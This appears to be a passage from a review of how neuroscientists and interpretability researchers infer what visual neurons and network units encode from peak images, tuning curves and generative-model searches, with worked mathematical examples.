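Geirhos and colleagues give an example in which optimisation doesn't remove something that merely appears alongside the feature a unit responds to. If every cow in a network's training photographs stands on grass, a unit may respond to grass and not to cows, yet its peak image may show a realistic cow on grass. Anyone looking at the image would probably conclude that the unit responds to cows. The image would even pass Geirhos and colleagues' layer-by-layer comparison of how a network processes peak images and photographs, since it looks like an ordinary photograph of a cow.

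Someone who ranks photographs can make the same mistake, but Manheim and Garrabrant wouldn't call it causal Goodhart, because their causal variant requires an intervention. They classify the failure as regressional or extremal when a researcher only selects photographs and overlooks a shared cause. The distinction is useful because a larger and more varied collection, such as one that includes cows on sand or fields with no cows, can fix the ranking.

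An image search intervenes because it changes the pixels. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's causal cases involves intervening on an intermediate step between the goal and the proxy, and this has a plausible counterpart in vision. Normally, a feature in the picture activates units at an earlier stage, and these drive the unit under study. A search might find a speckled pattern that raises the response by activating the same earlier units, even though the feature is absent.

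To test a proposed cause, the experimenter has to vary it separately from what usually accompanies it. For the cow unit, four pictures would help a lot: a cow on grass, a cow on sand, empty grass and empty sand. If the unit responds equally to both pictures with grass and to neither of the others, the cow made no difference to its response.

Lad and colleagues have automated part of this process. They describe a neuron's supposed feature in words, use a text-to-image model to generate pictures from the description, and run the pictures through the neuron's digital twin. For V4 neurons, the predicted responses were extreme compared with those for natural images. Small rotations, shifts and changes of size raised the responses further, which helps to separate what the picture contains from how it is arranged. For V1 neurons, the pictures beat a random baseline.

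A badly wrong description should fail this test, so passing it is some evidence for the description. But the responses are the twin's predictions, and the text-to-image model has probably learned the same associations from its own training images, so it may well add grass when the prompt mentions only a cow.

The adversarial variant is mainly a concern for artificial networks. Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its peak images no longer match its behaviour on photographs. They therefore advise outside auditors, such as regulators, not to rely on these images. Nobody can rewire a monkey's neuron in a comparable way, and the monkeys' juice reward depends on looking at a dot, not on the neuron's response.

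### What a perfect search would leave open

All these problems concern flawed searches. Geirhos and colleagues also ask what anyone could learn from a perfect search, one that has no noise and always finds the true maximum.

They treat an image as a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and a response as a number in the same range. The user is given the images with the lowest and highest responses, along with the values of those responses, and must predict the response to every other image, using any rule.

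A user who always guesses halfway between a unit's lowest and highest responses is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for many kinds of function, no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any unit, there is another unit of the same kind, with the same four givens, for which the rule's largest error is at least half the range.

A single dimension is enough to see why. Let x run from 0 to 1, with the lowest response, 0, at x = 0 and the highest, 1, at x = 1. One unit stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs steadily to 1. Another climbs steadily to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. At the midpoint their responses are 0 and 1. The user has the same information about both units and has to make the same prediction for both, so the prediction must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. (The flat stretches mean that one unit has many lowest points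 and the other many highest points. Giving them a very slight slope would break the ties and barely change the gap.)

The user also can't answer the easier question of whether the response at the midpoint is closer to the highest or the lowest value. Geirhos and colleagues considered increasingly restrictive assumptions about the unit, with the following results.

| What the user knows about the unit | Can the user predict its response, exactly or approximately? | Can the user tell whether the response is closer to the highest or the lowest? |
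|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| The network fits some training data as well as possible | No | No |
| Its response has a known maximum steepness | No | Only if the maximum is low |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as the inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex (it curves upwards, like a bowl) | No | No |
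| It is a weighted sum of two or more inputs, plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that no rule comes with a guarantee, though some predictions may still be right. For convex functions, the worst-case error is at least a quarter of the range instead of half. Geirhos and colleagues add that their argument also applies when a user sees the five or ten best images, or the top-ranked photographs, since two simple functions can share all of these peaks and differ elsewhere.

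### A unit with two pixels

The row for weighted sums may be the most surprising, because such a unit is about as simple as a visual unit can be. Consider images with just two pixels, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and two units:

f = 0.9a + 0.1b

g = 0.1a + 0.9b

Both f and g respond most to (1, 1), with a response of 1, and least to (0, 0), with a response of 0. But at (1, 0), where only the first pixel is bright, f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.1. The peak image, in which both pixels are bright, does not show that one pixel matters nine times as much as the other.

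Geirhos and colleagues use a different pair in their proof, with the lowest response at (0, 1) and the highest at (1, 0). The functions a and 1 − b both fit, but at (1, 1) they give 1 and 0. They also list a lowest response at (0, 0) among the cases where the user can recover the function, but f and g show that the user can't if the highest response is at (1, 1). This doesn't affect the theorem, which doesn't cover that case.

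If we keep the same two units but fix the total contrast, so that a² + b² = 1, the search can no longer turn both pixels all the way up. The peak of f moves to about (0.99, 0.11) and that of g to about (0.11, 0.99). Each peak image is now proportional to its unit's weights. Multiplying the first by its peak response, about 0.906, recovers f's weights, 0.9 and 0.1.

A penalty can do the same job as a fixed limit. Maximising f − (a² + b²)/2 gives a peak at (0.9, 0.1), and these coordinates are the weights. In a remark on their theorem, Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation, meaning a penalty of this sort, could make such functions predictable from their peaks.

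If the experimenter instead fixes total brightness, so that a + b = 1, the peak images are (1, 0) for f and (0, 1) for g. These images show which pixel matters more but not by how much, since weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would produce the same image as 0.9 and 0.1.

The units were the same each time and the search was perfect, so only the image space determined whether the peak image revealed nothing about the weights, just their order, or their exact ratio. Even with fixed contrast, the peak image gives the ratio only if we already know that the unit is a weighted sum. A unit that responded at 0.906 to (0.99, 0.11) and hardly at all to any other image would have the same peak.

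### How far the smoothness of real units helps

One could reply that the theorem concerns guarantees in the worst case, and that the neurons in a monkey's brain were not selected to be hard to interpret. Real units might be smooth and orderly enough for their peaks to be informative, even if other units with the same peaks are mathematically possible. Geirhos and colleagues accept that their analysis covers the worst case. They point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they leave open how often training produces them.

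The theorem's scoring is also strict, because it counts the largest error on any image, including images that look like static. A rule could work for nearly every photograph and still fail. The one-dimensional example doesn't depend on this strictness, though. Its two units differ by half the range when averaged over all x, so a rule that had to cover both would do badly on ordinary inputs too.

Smoothness can help, and the one-dimensional example shows how much of it is necessary. The average slope from the lowest point to the peak is 1. If the response can climb at a slope of up to 2, both of the troublesome units are still possible, so the limit doesn't help. If the maximum slope is 1.2, the response at the midpoint must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, which is a fairly good prediction. If the maximum is 1, only a straight line fits. So for smoothness to help, the response must climb at a nearly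 constant rate, not merely avoid jumps.

With more dimensions, smoothness also constrains the response only near the peak. If the response can't change by more than L per unit of distance, an image at distance D from the peak must evoke at least the peak response minus L × D. When D equals the whole response range divided by L, this bound falls to the minimum response and gives no information. Many photographs may be at least that far from any given peak image.

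The recordings fit this picture fairly well. In *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, Wang and Ponce (2022) found smooth, bell-shaped tuning around neurons' response peaks. In 55 later experiments with a different generator, they measured responses along 1,088 directions from where a search had ended, and found significant changes along 445. After searches that had clearly raised the firing rate, 52 percent of the curves with significant changes were bell-shaped and 12 percent only rose or only fell.

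This is good evidence that typical neurons don't have isolated spikes for peaks, but the measurements covered only a limited range of image changes on either side of the end point. In their work on level sets, Wang and Ponce proposed that artificial units in higher layers can be treated as simple hills, where the response depends only on the distance from the peak, but only close to that peak and not across the whole image space. The smoothness reply is therefore strongest for images that resemble the peak, and much weaker for the centipede neuron's truck and bridge.

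In an experiment by Borowski and colleagues, participants saw images made to activate a unit as much or as little as possible, then chose which of two photographs would activate it more. They did better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues reply that this doesn't contradict the theorem, because for every unit whose response a person predicts correctly, there is a possible unit with the same peaks whose response the person would get wrong, and nobody knows in advance which kind of unit they have.

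That is true across all possible units, but networks don't learn all possible units equally often. If people regularly beat chance on units from a trained network, then misleading units must be less common there than helpful ones, at least for this task. The task was easy because one photograph evoked an extremely high response and the other an extremely low one, so the results give little idea of how people would do with moderate responses.

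Geirhos and colleagues also tested a prediction of their own theory, that simpler units should be easier to understand from the images that drive them hardest. For 84 units, they measured how sharply the search for such an image changed direction from step to step, and compared this with how well people had interpreted the unit. Units with straighter searches were easier to interpret (a correlation of −0.36 between turning and interpretability), but only when the analysis was limited to the first few steps. A second measure, the distance of the whole search from a straight line, showed no relationship with interpretability. They call the evidence preliminary. The reported correlation was also the strongest of many, each calculated over a different number of steps, so it needs retesting.

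Their practical advice is to use peak images to explore what a unit might do, but not to confirm it, and to combine them with other evidence, such as responses to photographs. The experimenter may already have some of that evidence. The theorem's user gets two images and two numbers, whereas a closed-loop search like that of Ponce and colleagues can record responses to as many as 10,000 presentations on its way to the peak. Most of those responses are below the maximum, and they rule out many tuning functions that the peak image alone would allow. But they are an uneven sample, because the search mostly tests images near the route it happened to take.

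## Whether units are tuned to a point or along a direction

The responses collected during a search rule out many tuning functions, but predicting the response to an untested image still requires a rule for generalizing from the tested ones. Visual neuroscientists have proposed two simple rules. Both describe each image as a list of numbers x, such as the measurements of a face or a generator's latent code.

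On the *axis account*, a unit's response r is a weighted sum of those numbers, the form that *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* gives for face cells:

r = c · x + c₀.

The weights c pick out a direction, the unit's axis, and c₀ is a constant. Only the image's position along the axis affects the response. On the *landscape account*, what matters is how close the image is to a preferred point p. A simple version is

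r = exp(−|x − p|² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how slowly the response falls with distance. The level sets are flat sheets at right angles to the axis in one case and shells around p in the other.

If a unit is tuned to a point, its peak image shows that point. If it is tuned along a direction, its response keeps rising as images move further in that direction, so the peak image is just the tested image that lies furthest along, and a larger set would have produced a different one.

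### Face cells that measure along an axis

The axis account comes mainly from work on face patches, small regions of the monkey's temporal lobe where many or most cells respond more to faces than to other objects. Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009), in *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, recorded from one such patch in three macaques. They used cartoon faces with 19 parameters, such as hair width, eyebrow slant and iris size, each with 11 possible values. All the parameters changed randomly and independently every 117 milliseconds, so the team could work out a separate tuning curve for each parameter.

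Of 272 cells, 90 percent were tuned to at least one parameter, and those cells were tuned to 2.8 parameters on average. Of the significant tuning curves, 62 percent peaked at one end of the parameter's range. Peaks at the most extreme values were six times as common as peaks at the values next to them, although the cartoons at these neighboring values looked much alike. Two thirds of the curves that peaked at one end had their minimum at the other, and on average these were nearly straight lines.

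The most extreme cartoons went beyond real faces. At one end of the eye-spacing range the cartoon was almost a cyclops, and no living primate has a face as long or as wide as the most extreme ones. If these cells do have a preferred point, it probably lies beyond any face a monkey will ever see.

Freiwald and colleagues used this result to criticise Tanaka's idea of a critical feature. For one of these cells, the critical feature would be a face with the best value of every parameter the cell is tuned to. That image alone would not show which features the cell measures and which only need to be present in some form. Some cells also had no single best image. When the team showed all 128 combinations of seven face parts, a cell often fired at its maximum for the whole face and for several incomplete ones.

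They also checked how two parameters combine. Multiplying a cell's separate tuning curves predicted its joint responses with an average correlation of 0.89, and adding them did almost as well, at 0.88. The axis equation requires adding, so these data are compatible with it but don't establish it.

In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017), Chang and Tsao replaced the cartoons with realistic faces. They built a face space of 50 dimensions, and according to The Scientist's *Primates Use Simple Code to Recognize Faces*, half were for appearance and half for shape. Fierce Electronics' *Researchers Crack the Brain's Facial-Recognition Code* reports that Chang and Tsao showed 2,000 of these faces to two macaques and recorded 205 neurons. Each cell's firing rate was proportional to the face's position along a single axis.

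Each cell's response also stayed flat when faces varied at right angles to its axis, according to the paper's highlights, which Bownds (2017) reprints in *Cracking the brain's code for facial identity*. Two faces could therefore look quite different and still drive a cell equally. The highlights also state that about 200 cells are enough to reconstruct a face. This is plausible if the equation holds, because each cell supplies one linear equation and a face has only 50 unknown coordinates. But a good reconstruction shows that the cells together carry the information, and it would still be possible if each cell's tuning departed somewhat from a straight line.

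Chang and Tsao compared their axis model with an exemplar model, in which cells are tuned to particular faces, and judged their own more efficient, robust and flexible. Tsao told reporters that they had "cracked the code" for facial identity. In a commentary, Rossion and Taubert (2017) reject that claim. They argue that a cell which fires for a single person was always a straw man, since researchers had long proposed that many cells together represent a face. That is a fair complaint about the publicity, but it doesn't settle whether cells are tuned to a point or along a direction, because a cell could be broadly tuned around a preferred face and still respond to other people's faces.

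The two models may also describe different parts of the brain, although Cao (2025) presents them as opposite extremes. *Simple and complex cells revisited* places axis coding in the inferotemporal cortex and exemplar coding in the medial temporal lobe, where some human neurons respond to very different pictures of one celebrity. The axis idea also applies beyond faces. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes V4 neurons whose responses change gradually and roughly linearly between their least and most activating images.

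A more serious difficulty for the axis account comes from Tsao's own group. If a cell has one axis, any varied set of images should reveal the same one. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, showed monkeys 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects, and described every image by 60 features taken from an artificial network. They fitted each face cell's axis separately for objects and for faces. The two axes were essentially unrelated, and neither explained any of the variation in responses to the other kind of image. In some cells they pointed in opposite directions.

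When Shi and colleagues refitted the axes in 20-millisecond windows, the face axis at first pointed the same way as the object axis. About 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the face axis reversed along the main dimensions in 62 percent of the cells in one patch, while the object axis did not change. This timing doesn't fit tuning to a fixed point. Such tuning could produce opposite axes if the point lay between the objects and most of the faces, but the axes would then be opposite from the start. The response would be stronger for objects closer to the faces and weaker for faces farther beyond the point. For cells whose face axis reverses, a firing rate averaged from 50 to 200 milliseconds, the measure used in many closed-loop searches, mixes two tuning functions.

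### Hills in a landscape of images

Wang and Ponce proposed the landscape account in their 2022 paper on the ventral stream, the brain's pathway for recognising objects. They see a tuning curve, such as one for orientation, as a slice through a landscape with many more dimensions. In their account, a neuron's response reflects how close an image is to a "prototype" and depends much less on the direction in which the image differs from it. In *Charting the Landscape of Ventral Stream Neural Code on Generative Image Manifolds*, Wang (2023) compares such neurons to place cells in the hippocampus, which fire when an animal is near a certain spot.

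As part of the case for tuning to a point, Wang argues that natural images form a bounded space, so a neuron whose response varies continuously over it must have a maximum somewhere. That is true, but a unit tuned along a direction also has a maximum in a bounded space, at the edge. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect a peak from which the response falls in every direction.

The real evidence comes from recordings in two monkeys. Wang and Ponce ran closed-loop searches with the DeePSim generator, then mapped the responses around the place where each search ended. They summarised the path of the search by its three main directions, the first of which reproduced the final image. They then drew a sphere in the space of those directions, with a radius equal to the length of the final code. Sampling the half of the sphere around the final image in steps of 18 degrees gave them 101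 different pictures. Lengthening a code in this generator mainly raises the picture's contrast, so keeping the length fixed kept contrast roughly steady.

The pictures significantly affected the response in 104 of 110 maps, and the response usually fell off smoothly in every direction. To measure the width of the hill, Wang fitted each map with a Kent function, the counterpart of a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. For a perfectly round hill it is

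r = A · exp(κ cos θ) + b,

where θ is the angle from the peak, A sets the height, b is the baseline and κ is larger for narrower hills. A further term allows the hill to be longer in one direction. The fits explained a median of 72 percent of the variation between images, when noise in the recordings limited any fit to about 88 percent. Most of the hills had one peak and were fairly round.

Tuning also became narrower along the pathway. Among the 96 maps with reasonable fits, the average κ was 0.72 at the border of V1 and V2 (the next visual area), 1.82 in V4 and 3.19 in the inferotemporal cortex. Units in seven artificial networks showed the same trend from early layers to late ones.

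Wang also compared tuning widths between kinds of image, using a scale called LPIPS that measures how different two pictures look. The average width was 0.37 for generated images, 0.16 for simple curved shapes and 0.15 for Gabor patches. Wang takes this as a sign that classic stimuli underestimate the extent of a neuron's tuning. The figures support that, but a tuning curve can't extend further than the images used to measure it, and the widths closely track the variety of the images. Two generated images differed by 0.47 on average, two curved shapes by 0.17 and two Gabor patches by 0.16.

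### Why the best stimulus may lie on the edge

DiMattina and Zhang proved a theorem that seems to favour the axis account. In a broad class of networks, the stimulus that drives a unit hardest always lies on the boundary of the set of allowed stimuli, and the unit's response has no local peak inside the set.

The theorem has three main conditions. Each element's output must rise whenever its total input rises. The connections must converge, so that no layer has more elements than the layer before it. The connection weights must be nondegenerate, meaning that no element's inputs duplicate some combination of its neighbours' inputs. The theorem covers networks that pass signals only forwards, and networks with feedback loops if their activity is stable.

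A network with one hidden layer shows why it works. Let the hidden elements have activities h = g(Wx), where x is the stimulus, W holds the weights and g is a rising function. The unit's response is r = g(v · h). If the stimulus changes slightly, the response changes in proportion to

Wᵀ D v,

where D contains the slopes of the hidden elements, all of them positive. At a hilltop inside the set, this quantity would have to be zero. But D v is zero only if the unit has no inputs, and under the conditions on W, multiplying by Wᵀ can't turn a nonzero list into zero. So from any interior stimulus there is some small change that raises the response. A search can keep climbing until it reaches a limit on contrast, brightness or whatever else the experimenter has fixed.

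If firing rates can saturate, the response may have a flat top, but DiMattina and Zhang showed that it still can't have a peak in the interior of the stimulus space from which every change to the stimulus lowers the response. An experimenter who trusts the conditions can therefore test only stimuli on the boundary.

Dropping convergence is enough to allow a hill. Suppose one input x feeds two hidden elements, and the unit subtracts one from the other:

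r = s(x + 1) − s(x − 1), with s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Both hidden elements respond more as x rises, but the unit's response is 0.46 at x = 0 and only 0.10 at x = 3 or x = −3. Real visual systems probably don't meet the condition either, since V1 has far more neurons than the optic nerve has fibres. Many image-recognition networks also have more elements in their first layer than the picture has pixel values. The theorem therefore explains how the limits alone can produce a peak, but it doesn't show that they produce the peaks in V4 or PIT.

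The theorem is also compatible with Wang's maps. If the allowed codes are all those up to a certain length, they fill a ball, and every picture in the maps came from the surface of that ball. A peak in the middle of a map is therefore still on the ball's boundary, where the theorem can predict it to be.

### How the choice of images can produce either shape

Consider a unit with a preferred point at x = 3:

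r = exp(−(x − 3)² / 2).

Two experimenters can disagree about the shape of this unit's tuning just because they centred their stimuli differently. One who tests it from −1 to 1 sees the response keep rising, from almost 0 to 0.14, and concludes that the unit has a ramp. Another who tests it from 1 to 5 sees the response climb from 0.14 to 1 and fall back to 0.14, and concludes that it has a bell.

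The opposite mistake is just as easy. Take a purely linear unit, r = c · z, and test it on latent codes z that all have length R. Then

r = |c| R cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the code and the unit's axis. The response is at its maximum at 0 degrees, 87 percent of it at 30 degrees, half at 60 and zero at 90. On a map like Wang's, this unit would have a smooth, round peak, and the peak would look the same in whichever directions the experimenter moved away from it. In ten of the experiments Wang did try other directions, including random ones, and obtained comparable maps. A round hill and a linear unit both predict that result.

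In fact, fixing the length of the code removes most of the difference between the accounts. If z and the preferred point p both have length R, then

|z − p|² = 2R² − 2 z · p.

On the sphere, a code further along the direction of p is always closer to p, so a map there can't show whether a unit is sensitive to distance or to direction. The bell-shaped hill from the start of this section becomes a constant times exp(κ cos θ), with κ = R²/σ². An axis unit whose firing rate grows exponentially with its weighted sum gives the same formula, which is the round Kent function.

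A linear unit's response at 60 degrees is halfway between its responses at 0 and 90 degrees. With the average κ of each area, the Kent function reaches its halfway point at 54 degrees for the V1 and V2 sites, 45 for V4 and 37 for the inferotemporal cortex. The average early site is therefore barely narrower than a linear unit on this map. The later sites are too narrow to be purely linear in the codes, but a response that rises along one direction and steepens towards the top could still account for them.

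There are better ways to tell the two apart:

- Go further. A hill must eventually come down on the far side of its peak, while a ramp doesn't. The experimenter has to extend the range without simply raising contrast, which could make the response level off for other reasons.
- Move sideways at a place well away from the peak. Add a second dimension to the unit above, so that r = exp(−((x − 3)² + y²) / 2), and test it only where x and y lie between −1 and 1. Along x it still looks like a ramp. But at x = 1 the response is 0.14 when y = 0 and 0.08 when y is 1 or −1, a drop of 39 percent. An axis unit would show no drop.

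Chang and Tsao's face cells responded about equally to faces that differed only in directions perpendicular to the cell's preferred axis. This is good evidence against tuning to a point just beyond the tested faces, since responses would then fall with distance from that point in every direction. It doesn't rule out a response that rises along the axis, peaks beyond the tested faces and then falls, because that response would also be flat in the perpendicular directions.

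Wang's thesis includes another relevant test, although Wang designed it to compare brain areas. In each session, one search used all 4,096 dimensions of the latent space, and a parallel search for the same site used only 50, chosen at random. All the codes had the same length, so for a unit linear in the codes, the best response in the 50-dimensional space should be only about 11 percent of the best in the full space (the square root of 50/4,096). But the restricted search produced about as large an increase as the full search at the V1 and V2 sites, 84 percent as large in V4, and 71 percent as large in the inferotemporal cortex.

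Wang explains this with a model hill that slopes in some dimensions and is nearly flat in the others. If only a few dimensions matter, even a small random space will usually contain an image near the top. On this model, the inferotemporal sites lose more because more dimensions matter to them. The result is evidence against linear units but doesn't rule them out. The full searches lasted only a few dozen rounds and may have stopped far below the maximum, which would make the restricted searches look better.

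### Tuning curves around the end of a search

In their 2026 paper, Wang and Ponce measured tuning in the latent space of BigGAN, which generates whole objects. They moved along straight lines, so the codes no longer had a fixed length. They ran each BigGAN search in parallel with a DeePSim search, then averaged the final BigGAN codes to get a centre and moved away from it along 10 to 20 directions. They chose nine pictures along each direction, the furthest of which was 0.40 from the centre on the LPIPS scale.

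These are the 55 experiments in four monkeys discussed earlier in connection with smoothness. Curves along the tested directions, or axes, counted as bell-shaped if they had a single peak away from both ends of the range, and as ramp-shaped if they only rose or only fell. The results depended strongly on how well the search had gone.

| Search beforehand | Axes tested | Axes with significant tuning | Bell-shaped | Ramp-shaped | Neither |
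|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised the firing rate strongly | 660 | 342 | 178 (52%) | 41 (12%) | 123 (36%) |
| Did not | 436 | 103 | 26 (25%) | 37 (36%) | 40 (39%) |

(The two groups add up to 1,096 axes, eight more than the stated total of 1,088, which is too small a discrepancy to matter.)

Wang and Ponce conclude that the same kind of neuron can show either shape, depending on how close the images are to its peak. After a good search, the centre is near the peak and the response falls on both sides, while after a poor search the centre is still on the slope. The peaks were closer to the centre on average after successful searches (0.18) than after unsuccessful ones (0.25), which fits this explanation.

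This reading is plausible, and the bell-shaped curves are better evidence for hills than the maps on the sphere were, because the response of a unit linear in the code would have kept rising on one side. But the experimenters didn't control which searches succeeded, and sites with ramp-shaped tuning may be harder to optimise. A poor recording may also have both spoiled the search and blurred the curves. A stronger test would measure the same site twice, once with the lines centred on the end of a successful search and once with the centre moved down the slope. If the landscape account is right, many of the bell-shaped curves should become ramps when the centre is moved.

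Wang's thesis has something close to this. While one site drove a search, the electrodes also recorded from others, for which the final image had not been optimized. Their maps looked more like ramps. All the sites recorded in a session were tested with the same images, so the images alone can't explain the difference. It fits the idea that the driving site was near its peak and the others were not.

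The lines went no further than 0.40 from the centre on the LPIPS scale, while two random photographs differ by about 0.56, so a curve that falls within that range might rise again further out. A curve also counted as a bell if it had a single peak anywhere short of the ends, so one that climbed across most of the range and dipped only at the last picture would have qualified.

This partly reconciles the landscape results with the face-cell results. Freiwald and colleagues centred their cartoons on an average face, whereas Wang and Ponce centred their pictures on an image selected partly from the neuron's own responses. If a neuron's response peaked outside the range of faces, its tuning curve would look like a ramp in the first experiment and a bell in the second. The ramp would still be the more useful description for predicting responses to faces.

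But sampling can't explain every difference in the shape of tuning curves. Suzuki and Tanaka (2011), in *Development of monotonic neuronal tuning in the monkey inferotemporal cortex*, kept the images fixed and changed the animals' training. They used nine animal-like shapes in three groups of three similar ones. In one period, two monkeys only had to tell the groups apart, and in the other they also had to distinguish shapes within a group. The second monkey did the two periods in reverse order, so familiarity alone shouldn't explain the result. After the harder training, more cells responded most to a shape at the edge of the set, and their responses fell away from it in a more consistent direction. The training either changed the curves from bells to ramps or moved their peaks outwards, but nine shapes are too few to show which.

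### Where on the curve a neuron is most informative

Both accounts so far concern how to describe a neuron's responses. A separate question is which responses are most useful for telling one image from another, and for small differences the answer is usually those on the slope. A standard measure, Fisher information, makes this precise. If the noise has a constant variance s², the information about a small change in x is

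J(x) = r′(x)² / s²,

where r′ is the slope of the tuning curve. At the top of a bell the slope is zero, and so is J.

If the unit with its peak at x = 3 has a maximum of 40 spikes per second, moving the stimulus from 3 to 3.2 lowers the response by only 0.8 spikes per second, while moving it from 2 to 2.2 raises the response by 4.8. The same change in the image has six times the effect on the side of the curve as at the peak, so this neuron is worst at registering small differences around its peak image. A unit with a linear ramp registers small differences equally well everywhere, because the slope is constant.

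The rule has an exception for noisy neurons. Citing a 2006 analysis by Butts and Goldman, Wang writes that the peak can be the most informative part of the curve when responses vary a lot from trial to trial. Roughly, the noise hides small differences, but a very high firing rate still narrows down what the animal is seeing because few images could have caused it, while almost any image far from the peak could cause a low rate. Whether slope or peak matters more therefore depends on the noise and on whether the task is to spot a feature or to compare two versions of it.

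Wang accepts that neurons are informative below their maximum but still starts from the peak, arguing that later areas can interpret a change in firing only relative to a reference point, which is the neuron's preferred combination of features. This is a good reason for researchers to use the peak as a landmark when looking for slopes, but a weaker reason to think that the brain does so. A later area can recover a face's position by adding up the outputs of many cells with ramp-shaped tuning, even if no cell has a preferred face.

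*How Behavioral Constraints May Determine Optimal Sensory Representations* (Salinas, 2006) argues that the best shape for a sensory neuron's tuning curve depends on what later neurons have to do. In the model, a few noisy sensory neurons drive a larger number of motor neurons through weighted sums, and a computer searches for the sensory tuning curves that best reproduce the desired motor responses. The best curves are ramps when those responses rise or fall steadily with the stimulus, and go up and down when the responses do.

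Changing only how often each stimulus occurred never produced ramps. Salinas suggests that neurons might treat contrast differently from orientation because a high-contrast object is more likely to call for action, while bars at different angles matter about equally. With depth, nearby and distant objects call for opposite eye movements, but many actions are possible in between. For this case, the model produces a mixture of ramps, bell-shaped curves and sloped curves with a bump. Salinas reports that V4 neurons show the same mixture.

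## Whether a different set of images yields a different feature

An experimenter's choice of images can make a bell-shaped tuning curve look like a ramp. Two experimenters using different images may also report different features for the same neuron, such as curved edges and birds.

No experiment can cover all possible images, so experimenters have to choose. As Xiao explains in *Seeing Context* (2023), they pick images according to what they already think a neuron does, and people who study face neurons mostly compare faces with other objects.

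### Simple patterns and natural scenes

In December 2005, *Nature Neuroscience* published two essays on whether to study vision with natural scenes or with simple artificial patterns. In *A natural approach to studying vision*, Felsen and Dan (2005) argue that natural stimuli are vital. Most ideas about sensory processing come from experiments with bars, gratings (sets of parallel stripes) and other patterns that researchers can vary one property at a time. Felsen and Dan share other researchers' doubt that such work alone can explain how animals use vision in everyday life.

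Xiao points out that the simple approach assumes experimenters can measure a neuron's properties in isolation and then combine them, unchanged, to explain its behaviour in a busy scene. The brain is nonlinear, so this assumption may be wrong. A neuron that responds to a single bar might stop responding when other bars surround it, and no experiment with single bars would reveal that.

Nicole Rust and Anthony Movshon disagreed in "In praise of artifice". They accept that a good model of vision must predict responses to natural scenes, but they don't think photographs make good probes, because too many properties of a photograph vary together. An experimenter can design artificial patterns that vary those properties separately.

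One example in their favour comes from the retina. *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* examines how cells combine light from neighbouring points within their receptive fields. White noise, a random flicker with as much fine detail as coarse, revealed the scale at which they do this, but a natural movie did not. In natural scenes, detail that is ten times as fine has only about a hundredth of the power, so blurring away the finest detail hardly changed the movie or how well the model predicted the cells' responses.

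Artificial patterns can also expose faults in a model. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* describes a model of human vision fitted to photographs that people had rated for quality. The model misrepresented basic effects such as cross-masking, in which one pattern makes another harder to see. Tests with simple patterns revealed the fault and suggested how to correct it.

Dyballa, Field and colleagues (2026), in *Functional organization and natural scene responses across mouse visual cortical areas*, compared the responses of the same mouse neurons to gratings and to photographs of natural scenes. Neurons that responded more to the photographs preferred either coarse or fine stripes, while those that responded best to gratings preferred medium-width stripes and were concentrated in layer 6 of the cortex. An experimenter who kept only the neurons that respond well to medium-width stripes would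 therefore tend to leave out the ones most responsive to natural scenes.

The two sides share a standard for success. According to *Do we know what the early visual system does?* (2005), whose authors include both Dan and Rust, people can claim to know what the visual system does once they can predict its responses to arbitrary stimuli, including natural ones. *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli* makes a similar point two decades later, and attributes much of the dispute to uncertainty about how to reach a common goal. By that standard, a feature found with either kind of image has to hold up with the other.

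Xiao also tested whether unnatural viewing conditions distort the results, by letting monkeys look freely at natural pictures. Neurons throughout the pathway kept their usual selectivity and small receptive fields, and their responses changed with each eye movement. This makes the selectivity less likely to result from fixing the monkey's gaze, but it leaves open whether bars and gratings can account for a neuron's response to a scene.

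### Two generators, one recording site

To test whether a different set of images yields a different feature, Wang and Ponce ran two closed-loop searches at once on the same recording site, one with DeePSim and one with BigGAN.

DeePSim tends towards textures but is very flexible, though only about 500 of its 4,096 dimensions account for the visible variation. When Wang and Ponce used each generator to reconstruct random photographs, DeePSim came much closer than BigGAN. It can also make pictures unlike any in its training set, such as scrambled or colour-inverted ones. BigGAN produces photorealistic objects, and it tends to return something object-like whatever the target. Its codes contain 256 numbers, half of which set the kind of object and half properties such as pose and size. On a standard measure of how far a set of images departs from real photographs, BigGAN scores about 10, DeePSim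 about 197 and white noise about 416.

In each session, a single site drove both searches, and the monkey saw pictures from the two mixed together. A change in the monkey's attention or in recording quality would therefore affect both. Both searches used the same algorithm except for its step size, which Wang and Ponce had adjusted for each generator using artificial units. They kept 154 of 170 sessions, 90 from one monkey and 64 from the other. Some sites were used in several sessions, so not all sessions are independent.

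| Area | Sessions | Successful DeePSim searches | Successful BigGAN searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 | 10 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| V4 | 38 | 37 (97%) | 20 (53%) |
| PIT | 106 | 67 (63%) | 65 (61%) |

The generators had similar success rates in PIT mainly because DeePSim did worse there than in V4. Its success rate fell from 97 percent in V4 to 63 percent in PIT, while BigGAN's rose from 53 to 61 percent, an increase that could easily be chance with this many sessions. Some PIT sites may have been difficult to work with, since a site that failed with one generator was more likely to fail with the other.

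A search counts as a "success" here if firing rises above its starting level. BigGAN's first pictures drove sites harder than DeePSim's in all three areas, so its searches had less room to raise firing further. The zero in V1 also depends on a strict statistical threshold. With a looser one, both searches succeeded in two of the ten V1 sessions.

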